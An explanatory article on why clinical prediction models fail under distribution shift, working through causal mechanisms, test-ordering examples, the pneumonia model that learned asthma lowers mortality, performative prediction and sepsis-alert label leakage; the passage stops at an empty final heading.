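# How features whose predictive value rests on unstable causes fail under distribution shift

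## How a feature can predict an outcome through a process that may change

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, called features (X), to guess an unknown fact, called the outcome (Y). A hospital's model might take a patient's age, temperature and laboratory results and return a probability that the patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) uses "prediction" as the field does, for any best guess at Y from X, including a diagnosis of a condition the patient already has.

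To train such a model, developers collect past cases with known features and outcomes, and a computer searches a family of candidate rules for the one with the smallest average error on those cases. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation; it is also called standard training. Deployment means using the finished model on new cases.

Good results in training carry over to deployment only if each combination of feature values X and outcome Y turns up about as often in the new cases as it did in the old ones. Those frequencies make up the joint distribution of X and Y, and any difference in it between training and use is a distribution shift. The usual check, scoring the model on a randomly held-back part of the data, cannot reveal a shift because the held-back cases come from the same source as the rest. Even a separately collected dataset may not reveal one. Dockès and colleagues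 note that if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, every study will tend to miss them.

Standard training uses any association that lowers the error, whatever its cause. This is often sensible. Dockès and colleagues point out that doctors find a raised body temperature useful, although it may be a consequence of one disorder and a cause of another. But some associations depend on things people can change, such as a treatment guideline or a habit of ordering tests. When people change these for their own reasons, an unchanged model becomes less accurate.

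### Causal graphs and mechanisms

Researchers draw a causal graph to show which process an association depends on. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines X as having a causal effect on Y if an intervention that forces X to one value rather than another changes the distribution of Y. The arrows have a direction because causation, unlike correlation, is generally not symmetric.

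Provided the graph has no loops and leaves out no common cause of its variables, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | its direct causes) × … × P(Xₙ | its direct causes)

The bar means "given". Each factor is a mechanism, the process that sets one variable's value based on the values of its direct causes. For a variable with no causes in the graph, the mechanism is how often each value occurs.

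A joint distribution can be factored in many ways besides the causal one, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use weather stations to show what is special about the causal one. Altitude affects temperature, but the joint distribution can be written correctly as either P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude) or P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature). Stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different heights, so P(altitude) differs between the countries, but P(temperature | altitude) stays roughly the same because the physics that makes high places cold is much the same. In the reversed factorization, both factors change. They generalize from such cases to the principle that mechanisms are separate modules, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. They add the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. Both are assumptions about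 how the world tends to work, and they may not hold in a particular hospital.

An environment is a setting, such as one hospital, one country or one year, in which all the mechanisms stay fixed. An unstable mechanism is one that may differ between the training data and the setting of use. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) defines a mechanism change as one in which one or more variables in the causal graph get a new P(variable | its direct causes) while the arrows stay the same. Arrows can change too. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new tax that begins to affect demand for a product, when that demand previously depended only on the product's price.

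### One changed mechanism, worked through

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a particular disease. Doctors often suspect it before they can prove it, and they order a test for 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. A model predicts the disease only from whether a doctor ordered the test, not from the test's result. The causal graph has one arrow, from disease to order, and two mechanisms, P(disease) and P(order | disease). The second mechanism is the doctors' ordering habit.

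Of 1,000 patients, 200 are sick. Doctors order the test for 180 of the sick patients and 80 of the 800 well ones. A patient with an order therefore has a 69% chance of being sick (180 of 260), and a patient without one has a 2.7% chance (20 of 740). Standard training finds these two probabilities, and both are correct.

The hospital then adopts a more cautious policy, and doctors order the test for 60% of well patients. The disease has not changed, and sick patients get the test as often as before. But 480 well patients now have an order alongside the 180 sick ones, so the chance of disease given an order falls to 180 in 660, or 27%, while the unchanged model still predicts 69%.

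Bayes' rule, which turns P(order | disease) around into P(disease | order), shows why this had to happen:

P(disease | order) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

The model learned P(disease | order), which depends on both mechanisms. Replacing the 0.1 with 0.6 lowers it to 0.27. The policy changed one factor in the causal factorisation, P(order | disease), but it changed both factors in the version a predictive model works with, P(order) × P(disease | order). The share of patients with an order rose from 26% to 66%, and an order became weaker evidence of disease. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen make the general point that, in a non-causal factorisation, a change to one physical mechanism changes many terms at once.

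### What gets worse: calibration and ranking

One of the two main ways to measure the damage is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) explain in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* that if a model gives a group of patients an average probability of 0.4, then 40% of them should have the outcome. The test-order model was perfectly calibrated in training, but after the policy change it predicts a 69% probability of illness for a group in which 27% are sick.

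AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the training data, the sick patient has an order and the well patient does not in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of random pairs of one sick and one well patient. Another 18% of pairs are ties, which add half of that, or 9%. The AUROC is therefore 0.90. Under the new policy, the same calculation gives 36% plus half of 58%, or 0.65.

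AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks cases, so it doesn't measure calibration, and either can change without the other. Suppose the doctors keep their old habit but the share of patients with the disease falls from 20% to 4%.

| | Training data | New ordering policy | Rarer disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Sick patients who get the test | 90% | 90% | 90% |
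| Well patients who get the test | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of disease, given an order | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| Chance of disease, given no order | 2.7% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Model's output, given an order | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

In both altered hospitals, patients with an order now have a 27% chance of disease, and the model overstates their risk by the same amount. In the hospital where the disease became rarer, the model still separates sick patients from well ones just as well as before, and someone who knows the new prevalence can correct its probabilities with a simple calculation. In the hospital with the new policy, refitting would lower the predicted risk to 27% for patients with an order and raise it from 2.7% to 5.9% for the others. This would restore calibration, but the AUROC would stay at 0.65 because an order carries less information there than it used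 to.

The rarer disease is one case of a general result proved in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). When the feature is an effect of the outcome and only the prevalence changes, AUROC stays the same but calibration fails. When the feature is a cause and only the mix of feature values changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, as long as the new values lie within the range of its training data, but its AUROC generally changes. To test this, van Amsterdam compared AUROC in the original studies of heart-disease models from a public registry with AUROC in 1,170 later validations. The relative change varied about eight times as much for models that forecast a future event, where features are mostly causes, as for diagnostic models. That fits the theory, though only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models,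 and a model's purpose is only a rough guide to whether its features are causes or effects. The result also does not cover a hospital that changes its ordering policy, because that changes the mechanism behind the feature.

### Four routes from feature to outcome

A test order predicts disease because disease leads doctors to order tests. A feature can predict an outcome in three other ways, each with its own weaknesses.

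A feature may cause the outcome, often through an intermediate step such as treatment. Suppose an irregular heartbeat raises the yearly risk of stroke to 5% in patients without a blood thinner and 2% in patients with one. If doctors treat 80% of those with the condition, their overall risk is 2.6%; if a shortage cuts treatment to 30%, it is 4.1%. The irregular heartbeat still causes strokes, but a model fitted before the shortage without data on treatment now underestimates the risk. Barboza and colleagues prove that when the mechanism of an intermediate variable changes, P(Y | all direct causes of Y) stays the same, but P(Y | an earlier cause) may not. A known risk factor can even look protective if patients who have it reliably get good care, as asthma did in one well-known pneumonia model. Predictions from direct causes can also fail if the outcome's own mechanism changes. Barboza and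 colleagues give the example of patients who develop resistance to a drug, so that the same dose has less effect.

Features that are effects of the outcome, like symptoms, are anticausal. Whether a feature is a cause or an effect can depend on where the outcome data came from. For models that read images, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) suggests asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. If a doctor labelled a skin lesion "suspicious" by looking at the photograph, editing the photograph would have changed the label, so the image is a cause of the label. If the label came from a laboratory that examined a piece of the lesion under a microscope, the edit would have made no difference, and the disease is a cause of the image. An anticausal feature is stable as long as P(X | Y) and the prevalence of the outcome both stay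 the same, but either can change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes weight loss as a sign of lung cancer. If a health service widens its screening, it finds patients earlier, when fewer of them have lost weight, so weight loss becomes a weaker sign even though the biology of the tumour is the same.

Two variables may also move together because they share a cause, which epidemiologists call confounding. In van Amsterdam's example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. Nobody would expect washing the fingers to help, but an insurer who only wanted to predict cancer could use them for years. The predictions could become unreliable if the number of people who smoke changed. When the distribution of the common cause changes, neither P(Y | X) nor P(X | Y) stays the same in general. The process that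 links the common cause to the feature can also change. Butler and colleagues consider a model that forecasts severe dementia and uses as a feature whether a patient has been prescribed donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. If the model is trained at a clinic that prescribes late, it learns to treat a prescription as a strong predictor of severe dementia, because patients there already have advanced symptoms when they get the drug. It would then greatly overestimate the risk for patients at a clinic that prescribes early, who are in much better condition when they get it.

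Finally, a feature can predict an outcome because of how cases were selected into the data. Imagine 1,000 people in a town, of whom 100 have a broken bone and, independently, 100 have pneumonia, so that 10 have both. A hospital admits everyone with either condition and one in ten of the remaining 810. Among its patients, 10% of those with a broken bone have pneumonia, compared with 90 of the 171 others, or 53%. A model trained on the hospital's records will learn that patients with a broken bone are much less likely to have pneumonia, although the two conditions are unrelated in the town. Castro and colleagues trace this kind of association to selection that depends on both the feature and the outcome, or on causes of each. Selection on the feature alone leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, and selection on the outcome alone leaves P(X | Y) unchanged. The association is correct and useful for predictions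 about patients on the same wards under the same admission rule, but it fails when the rule changes or the model is used in a general practice.

A feature is safe to use if P(Y | X) is the same in every environment where the model will be used. The direction of the arrows in the causal graph does not settle this by itself. A symptom does not cause the disease, but its relationship to the disease is stable across hospitals that have the same disease rate, the same symptom rate among sick patients, and the same symptom rate among well patients. The heartbeat in the stroke example is a cause, but its relationship to stroke changes between environments. A set of features for which P(Y | X) stays the same is called a stable feature set, and there are graphical rules for finding one when the graph is known.

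In practice one feature often predicts by several routes at once. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, works this out for linear relations among variables scaled to have variance 1. Let the outcome Y affect the feature X directly and also through an intermediate variable M, and let C be a common cause of X and Y. If C does not also act on M, then

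Cov(X, Y) = (effect of Y on X) + (effect of Y on M) × (effect of M on X) + (effect of C on X) × (effect of C on Y)

Suppose the direct effect of X on Y is 0.2, the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the common cause C adds another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to their covariance. The covariance is then 0.6, and a model trained only on X and Y learns that total. If C stops acting on X, the covariance drops to 0.4. The developers could not have known from the original pairs of X and Y that a third of the covariance depended on C.

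### Why the names for shifts do not name the cause

Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients is applied to older ones whose risk at a given age matches the model's predictions. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. Butler and colleagues use this last term only when P(X) stays constant. Wan and colleagues drop that condition because several things usually change together in clinics, which makes their broader definition more practical.

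The change to a rarer disease in the table is a textbook label shift. It is also a concept shift in the broader sense, because the chance of disease given an order fell from 69% to 27%. The new ordering policy causes the same fall, so it is a concept shift too, but it is not a label shift. The two changes need different remedies, but someone who looked only at patients with an order could not tell them apart, because 27% of those patients are sick in both cases.

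Butler and colleagues call the standard names for types of distribution shift "agnostic to causal structure". They note that a change in P(Y | X) can come from a changed mechanism, a shift in a hidden common cause, or selection. They illustrate this with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the input data differ and try the standard correction, which gives more weight to training cases resembling the new patients. It barely helps because the two hospitals use monitors that give different readings for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the monitors.

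Wan and colleagues cite a real example, a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) that was built on hospital patients and did worse on general practitioners' patients. They list it under label shift because clots are more common among hospital patients. But the model lost sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and well patients it classifies correctly), and a change in prevalence alone cannot change either. Clots or their symptoms must also have looked different in the two groups, perhaps because doctors had already screened the hospital patients.

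Castro and colleagues propose names for types of shift that point to a mechanism. Acquisition shift means that the scanner or its settings changed, manifestation shift means that the disease shows itself differently in the body, and annotation shift means that the people who label the images follow a different policy. These names are more useful but harder to assign, because someone has to know how the data were produced. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that, with only two variables, data from a single environment cannot distinguish a graph in which X causes Y from one in which Y causes X or one in which something else causes both.

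Explaining a real failure this way therefore requires showing that the model relies on a feature whose predictive value depends on an unstable mechanism, that the mechanism changed, and that this change caused the loss of accuracy. The test-order example meets all three conditions by construction. But suppose the disease also fell from 20% to 10% of patients in the month of the new policy. The chance of disease given an order would drop from 69% to 14%. The policy alone would have lowered it by 42 percentage points and the falling prevalence alone by 19, which add up to more than the actual drop of 55 points.

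## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by finding patients who could safely recover at home. In 1994, a hospital stay for pneumonia cost about $7,500 and home treatment at most $421 (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*). The researchers planned to train a model to estimate each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

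The main dataset covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that clinicians chose 46 features from more than 250 items in the records, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and a history of asthma.

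All the patients in the data were hospital patients. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that a model trained on such data learns the risk of dying in hospital. Using it to choose patients for home treatment meant assuming that those with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home. The 1997 paper states the same assumption and says the project needed it for practical reasons.

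### How accurate the models were

Rich Caruana, a member of the original team, later reanalyzed the data with new methods. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained five models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
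| LogitBoost (simple models added one at a time to correct earlier errors) | 0.849 |
| Additive model (a separate curve for each feature) | 0.854 |
| Additive model with some pairs of features | 0.858 |

The most accurate model of the 1990s was a neural network, which passes the features through layers of adjustable weights that people cannot easily interpret. The 2015 results table omits it, but Caruana and colleagues put its AUROC about 0.02 above that of logistic regression on these patients. They also cite a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, which comes from the 2005 paper and a second dataset. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The models there predicted any "dire outcome", which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Logistic regression also scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients but only 0.77 with 1,601, perhaps because of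 how the researchers selected its variables. A model made of readable rules reached 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network, so the team would have given up little accuracy by choosing a model it could read.

### From asthma to intensive care to survival

The readable model consisted of if-then rules, such as one that predicts high risk when systolic blood pressure is below 60. It also produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team showed this rule to its doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted most pneumonia patients with asthma at once, some straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died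 less often than other pneumonia patients.

As in the stroke example, the feature affects the outcome through treatment. The unstable mechanism here is P(care | asthma), the doctors' habit of treating asthmatics aggressively.

This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the 46 features because none of them records intensive care. The doctors also suggested that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help sooner. A third possibility is selection. Doctors may have admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia as a precaution and sent similar patients without asthma home. The asthmatics in the hospital data would then be less ill on average, and fewer would die even if intensive care did nothing for them. All three explanations produce the same association, but sending asthmatics home would do the most harm if intensive care had kept them alive.

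### What happens when a hospital acts on the prediction

Suppose 10,000 people with pneumonia come to a group of hospitals each year, and 1,000 of them have asthma. Doctors put every asthmatic in intensive care, where 5% of them die, but 25% would die at home. The other 9,000 patients go to ordinary wards, where 11% die. A model that uses only asthma as a feature correctly learns a risk of 5% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else.

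The hospitals now adopt a rule that anyone with a predicted risk below 6% goes home. All the asthmatics go home, and 250 of them die that year instead of 50. The model still predicts a 5% risk for them, and its AUROC falls from 0.53 to 0.44, which is worse than chance. An asthmatic's risk of death is still 5% in intensive care and 25% at home, but the share of asthmatics who get intensive care has fallen from all of them to none because the hospitals followed the model.

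Testing on held-back patients misses this danger, as it misses other shifts, and even gives a model a higher score for learning that asthmatics do well. Caruana points out that the same prediction would be right for an insurer estimating how many customers will die under existing care. It becomes wrong when someone uses it to decide who gets that care.

The team foresaw this harm and never used the neural network in a clinic, so no real patients were affected. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern, without seeing it directly, because the rules and the logistic regression had both learned it from the data. They could have corrected the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics. They held it back because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew to look for, such as a low risk for pregnant women who had also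 received aggressive treatment.

### Shifts that a model causes itself

Performative prediction studies predictions that change the outcomes they are about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described. A prediction can be self-fulfilling, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. It can also be self-negating, as when a traffic service reports a clear road and drivers fill it. The low risk predicted for asthmatics would be self-negating if hospitals gave them less care because of it.

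Standard training assumes a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction the distribution depends on which model is in use, so researchers write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings. The quantity of interest is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here "risk" means the model's average prediction error, and θ appears twice because the model both makes the predictions and influences the cases used to score them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which a deployed model changes its surroundings, those surroundings produce new data, and developers retrain the model on that data.

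Retraining, the usual remedy for distribution shift, fails in the pneumonia example. After the year in which 25% of asthmatics die at home, the retrained model predicts a 25% risk for them. The hospitals return them to intensive care, where 5% die. The next retrained model therefore predicts a 5% risk, and the hospitals send them home again. No prediction for asthmatics can be correct, because any figure below 6% leads to a death rate of 25% and any higher figure leads to one of 5%.

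The trouble comes from the sharp cutoff. In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one prediction will come true after publication if the outcome responds to predictions continuously, without jumps. Suppose doctors give intensive care to a share of asthmatics equal to four times their predicted risk, so 20% of them get it at a predicted risk of 5%, and all of them at 25%. The death rate is then

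25% − 0.8 × (predicted risk)

Starting from a prediction of 5%, successive retrainings give 21%, 8.2% and 18.4%, and eventually settle at 13.9%, where the prediction is right and retraining no longer changes it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable, and they compare it to an echo chamber because the data it produces match its predictions. They also present a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues (2020), who founded the field, that guarantees retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. With squared error, the death rate here must move by less than one percentage point for each point of change in the prediction. It moves by 0.8 points, so each retraining reduces the distance from 13.9% by a fifth.

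A stable model can still be a bad guide to treatment. At the stable rate of 13.9%, 139 of the 1,000 asthmatics die each year, compared with 50 when all of them received intensive care. The field's second standard, performative optimality, means having the lowest performative risk of any model, which does not measure deaths either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a model can lower its performative risk by predicting the current population better or by steering the population towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Outcomes are as easy to predict for patients who nearly always die as for patients who nearly always live. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the distributions they bring about, which is not enough for a hospital because such a model can still lead to more deaths.

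### Curves that doctors can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as a neural network in which doctors could find patterns like the asthma one before anybody used it. They chose generalised additive models, which have the form

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. Each f is a curve learned from the data that shows how much a feature adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Since the model only sums these amounts, a doctor can read the asthma term without understanding the rest. The more accurate version also has terms for pairs of features, which people can view as coloured maps. For pneumonia, it used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, giving 56 terms in all.

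In an invented example, a patient has baseline log-odds of death of −2.2, which is a 10% risk. An asthma term of −0.5 lowers the total to −2.7 and the risk to 6.3%. If an expert changes the term to +0.5, the risk becomes 15.4%. The fitted model did have a negative term for asthma, and Caruana and colleagues write that an expert can repair it by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They construct each term to average zero over the training patients, so an expert can remove one without biasing the predictions as a whole.

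The curves also revealed patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. He and his colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got care earlier or more aggressively, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits the terms. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The first may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model, whose estimates are less certain at that age. A curve shows that the model relies on a feature, but people still have to work out why the feature predicts death. (Other tests for reliance work on models that have no readable curves.)

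Caruana argues that deleting asthma from the data and retraining does not solve the problem. One reason is that the features in the 1997 paper include ten long-term conditions, one of which is asthma, and a count of how many of the ten each patient has. A model without the asthma feature could recover it exactly by subtracting the number of other listed conditions the patient has from the count. Wheezing and chronic lung disease carry some of the same information less precisely. When developers retrain without a feature, the remaining terms change to capture as much of its predictive value as they can. Caruana therefore recommends keeping such features during training and editing their terms afterwards.

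Leaving a condition out of a model can also hide a danger. The Pneumonia Severity Index is the preferred tool in American guidelines for deciding whom to admit, according to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*. It sorts patients into five classes and recommends home treatment for the lowest two. The coexisting illnesses it counts, as listed in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, are cancer and diseases of the liver, heart, kidneys and blood vessels of the brain, but not asthma or chronic lung disease. A 30-year-old asthmatic with none of these illnesses and no worrying physical findings falls into the lowest class, so a doctor who thinks asthma makes home treatment risky has to consider it separately.

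The expert who edits the model has to supply the right value for the asthma term, because hospital records contain no asthmatics who stayed at home. Setting the term to zero in the invented example gives a predicted risk of 10%, which is still far too low if the patient's risk at home is 25%.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

To choose between home and hospital, a doctor needs an estimate of the patient's risk in each. The pneumonia models gave a single number that blended the risks under whatever care patients had happened to receive:

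P(death | X) = P(care A | X) × P(death | X, care A) + P(care B | X) × P(death | X, care B)

The first factor in each product is the treatment habit, which may change when the model is used. A model could instead estimate the two risks separately and leave the habit out. If doctors sent more patients home, its estimates would remain valid as long as each treatment worked as well as before.

This requires data that record each patient's treatment and include similar patients who received each treatment. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. Its records cannot show what would happen to such patients without aspirin. Likewise, the 25% death rate at home in the invented pneumonia example is not in the original data, and no training method could recover it without further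 assumptions.

A few exceptions may be worse than none if the records don't show why doctors made them. Suppose doctors had sent home the 50 asthmatics with the mildest pneumonia, and one had died. The death rate would be 2% at home and about 5% in intensive care. The comparison would be fair only if the features included everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the patients' chances of survival, such as how ill each patient looked.

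Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would remove both problems, but Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that such a trial would be unethical, since some severely ill patients would end up at home. They planned instead to use records of patients treated at home and patients treated in hospital, and to predict outcomes separately for each setting. They also proposed a trial that would randomly select which doctors could consult the model, while leaving treatment decisions to the doctors.

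The 2005 paper used the first kind of data, with 2,287 patients treated at home or in hospital, but its models still did not include where a patient was treated as a feature. The neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues assumed their outcomes would have been the same. Firmer evidence comes from 18 patients whom doctors treated at home but the network would have sent to hospital. Three had a dire outcome, about nine times the rate among all patients treated at home, though 18 patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

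Once a model influences treatment, the hospital needs to record its predictions. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study predictions that affect the outcome directly. They show that when a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, past data cannot in general separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features, because no two identical patients ever get different predictions. Some randomness in the predictions solves this problem. A model that outputs only a few distinct values can also solve it, under further assumptions, because patients just either side of a cutoff are almost alike but get different predictions. Both methods require a stored prediction for each patient.

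The 2005 paper cites a trial similar to the second one proposed in 1997. It involved 1,743 pneumonia patients and gave doctors access to the output of a model that predicts death. The doctors used fewer hospital resources, and the trial found no harm to patients' well-being. The trial tested the model together with doctors who could overrule it, so an asthmatic patient with a low predicted risk could still be admitted.

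## Test orders and sepsis alerts that reflect what doctors already suspect

A test order exists only because a doctor, a nurse or a hospital protocol produced it, whereas a patient has asthma whether or not anyone records it. A model that uses orders as features therefore learns about the staff as well as the patients.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined orders for 272 common laboratory tests in the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of the tests (86%), the presence of an order was associated with the odds of surviving three years, whatever the result. For 174 tests, they also compared how accurately the result and the timing of the orders (time of day, day of the week and frequency) predicted survival. The timing was more accurate for 118 of these tests (68%).

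With so many patients, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the 86% is less striking than it looks. The comparison between timing and results is stronger evidence because it concerns accuracy. Agniel and colleagues conclude that hospital records are unsuitable for many research questions if researchers ignore how staff produce them, but that researchers can learn about patients' health from the records if they model those processes explicitly.

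### How a hospital's habits become a signal

The most obvious reason a test order can help predict sepsis is that the doctor already suspects it. A doctor who finds a patient confused and shivering may order a blood culture, in which a lab checks for bacteria by trying to grow them from a blood sample. The order reflects the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the database, such as the patient's appearance or a worried relative's account.

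Sicker patients also get more tests of every kind. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and had their general health graded by an anaesthetist. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data therefore ends up with a sicker group, which is a form of the selection described earlier.

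A change in staffing or timetables can also make test orders less predictive. Suppose nurses on a ward of 100 patients take routine blood samples at 6 a.m., and doctors order an extra test at 3 a.m. for the 10 patients who worry them most. Four of those 10 die, and so do three of the other 90. A model whose only input is whether a patient had a 3 a.m. test predicts a 40% risk for patients who had one and 3.3% for the rest, and its AUROC is 0.75. The hospital then moves the routine samples to 3 a.m. so that the results are ready for the morning round. Now every patient has a 3 a.m. test, so the model predicts a 40% risk for all of them and its AUROC drops to 0.5, even though the patients are no sicker than before and the doctors are worried about the same 10.

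Protocols also change what an order means, as the cautious testing policy did in the earlier example. If a guideline requires a blood culture for everyone with a fever, the order mostly shows that the patient had a fever.

### Predicting from orders without the results

In 2026, researchers repeated the comparison between orders and results with modern methods and several outcomes. They used 305,732 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained one model on laboratory results and vital signs, another on the pattern of test orders, and a third on both.

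| Outcome | AUROC from results and vital signs | AUROC from ordering patterns | AUROC from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Sepsis | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.882 | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.705 |

The researchers then looked for simple explanations of the signal. Long-term illness did not explain it, because the ordering model predicted death just as well among patients with no recorded chronic disease (AUROC 0.912). The hour of admission did not explain it either, since the AUROC was 0.901 for patients who arrived by day and 0.916 for those who arrived at night. Because antibiotic treatment is part of the definition of sepsis, the researchers also removed the features that recorded antibiotics and similar drugs. The ordering model's AUROC for sepsis fell only from 0.913 to 0.897.

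Adding orders to results improved the AUROC by at most 0.006. A laboratory value exists only if somebody ordered the test, so a model given only the results may already learn from which ones are missing. The small gain therefore may not mean that orders add little information once the values are known. Filling in the missing values may not stop a model from learning from which tests were done. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a system that estimates missing laboratory values before making its predictions, and acknowledges that the model can still partly access the pattern of measurements.

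### A sepsis alert that often came after the doctors had acted

Sepsis models are supposed to warn doctors early, so information from the doctors themselves is a particular problem. Epic Systems, a large American maker of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version used a weighted sum of features from a patient's record, including antibiotics, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

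Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The researchers counted doctors as already suspecting sepsis once they had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. A model could therefore raise an alarm before the official onset but after doctors already suspected sepsis.

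They used the highest score from each hospital stay in the period under study and, like the hospital, counted a score of six or more as an alert.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases that triggered an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

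Kamran and colleagues describe the problem as label leakage, in which the features reveal the answer because somebody already knows or suspects it. The University of Michigan's own account of the research, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suggests that the tool "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions".

The size of the drop depended on which order marked the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before a blood culture order and 0.61 for those made before an order for fluids, which was almost the same as for predictions made before the sepsis criteria were met. This fits the leakage explanation, because doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. But culture and lactate orders also tend to come earlier than treatment, and predicting earlier is harder for any model.

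### How much of the drop comes from leakage

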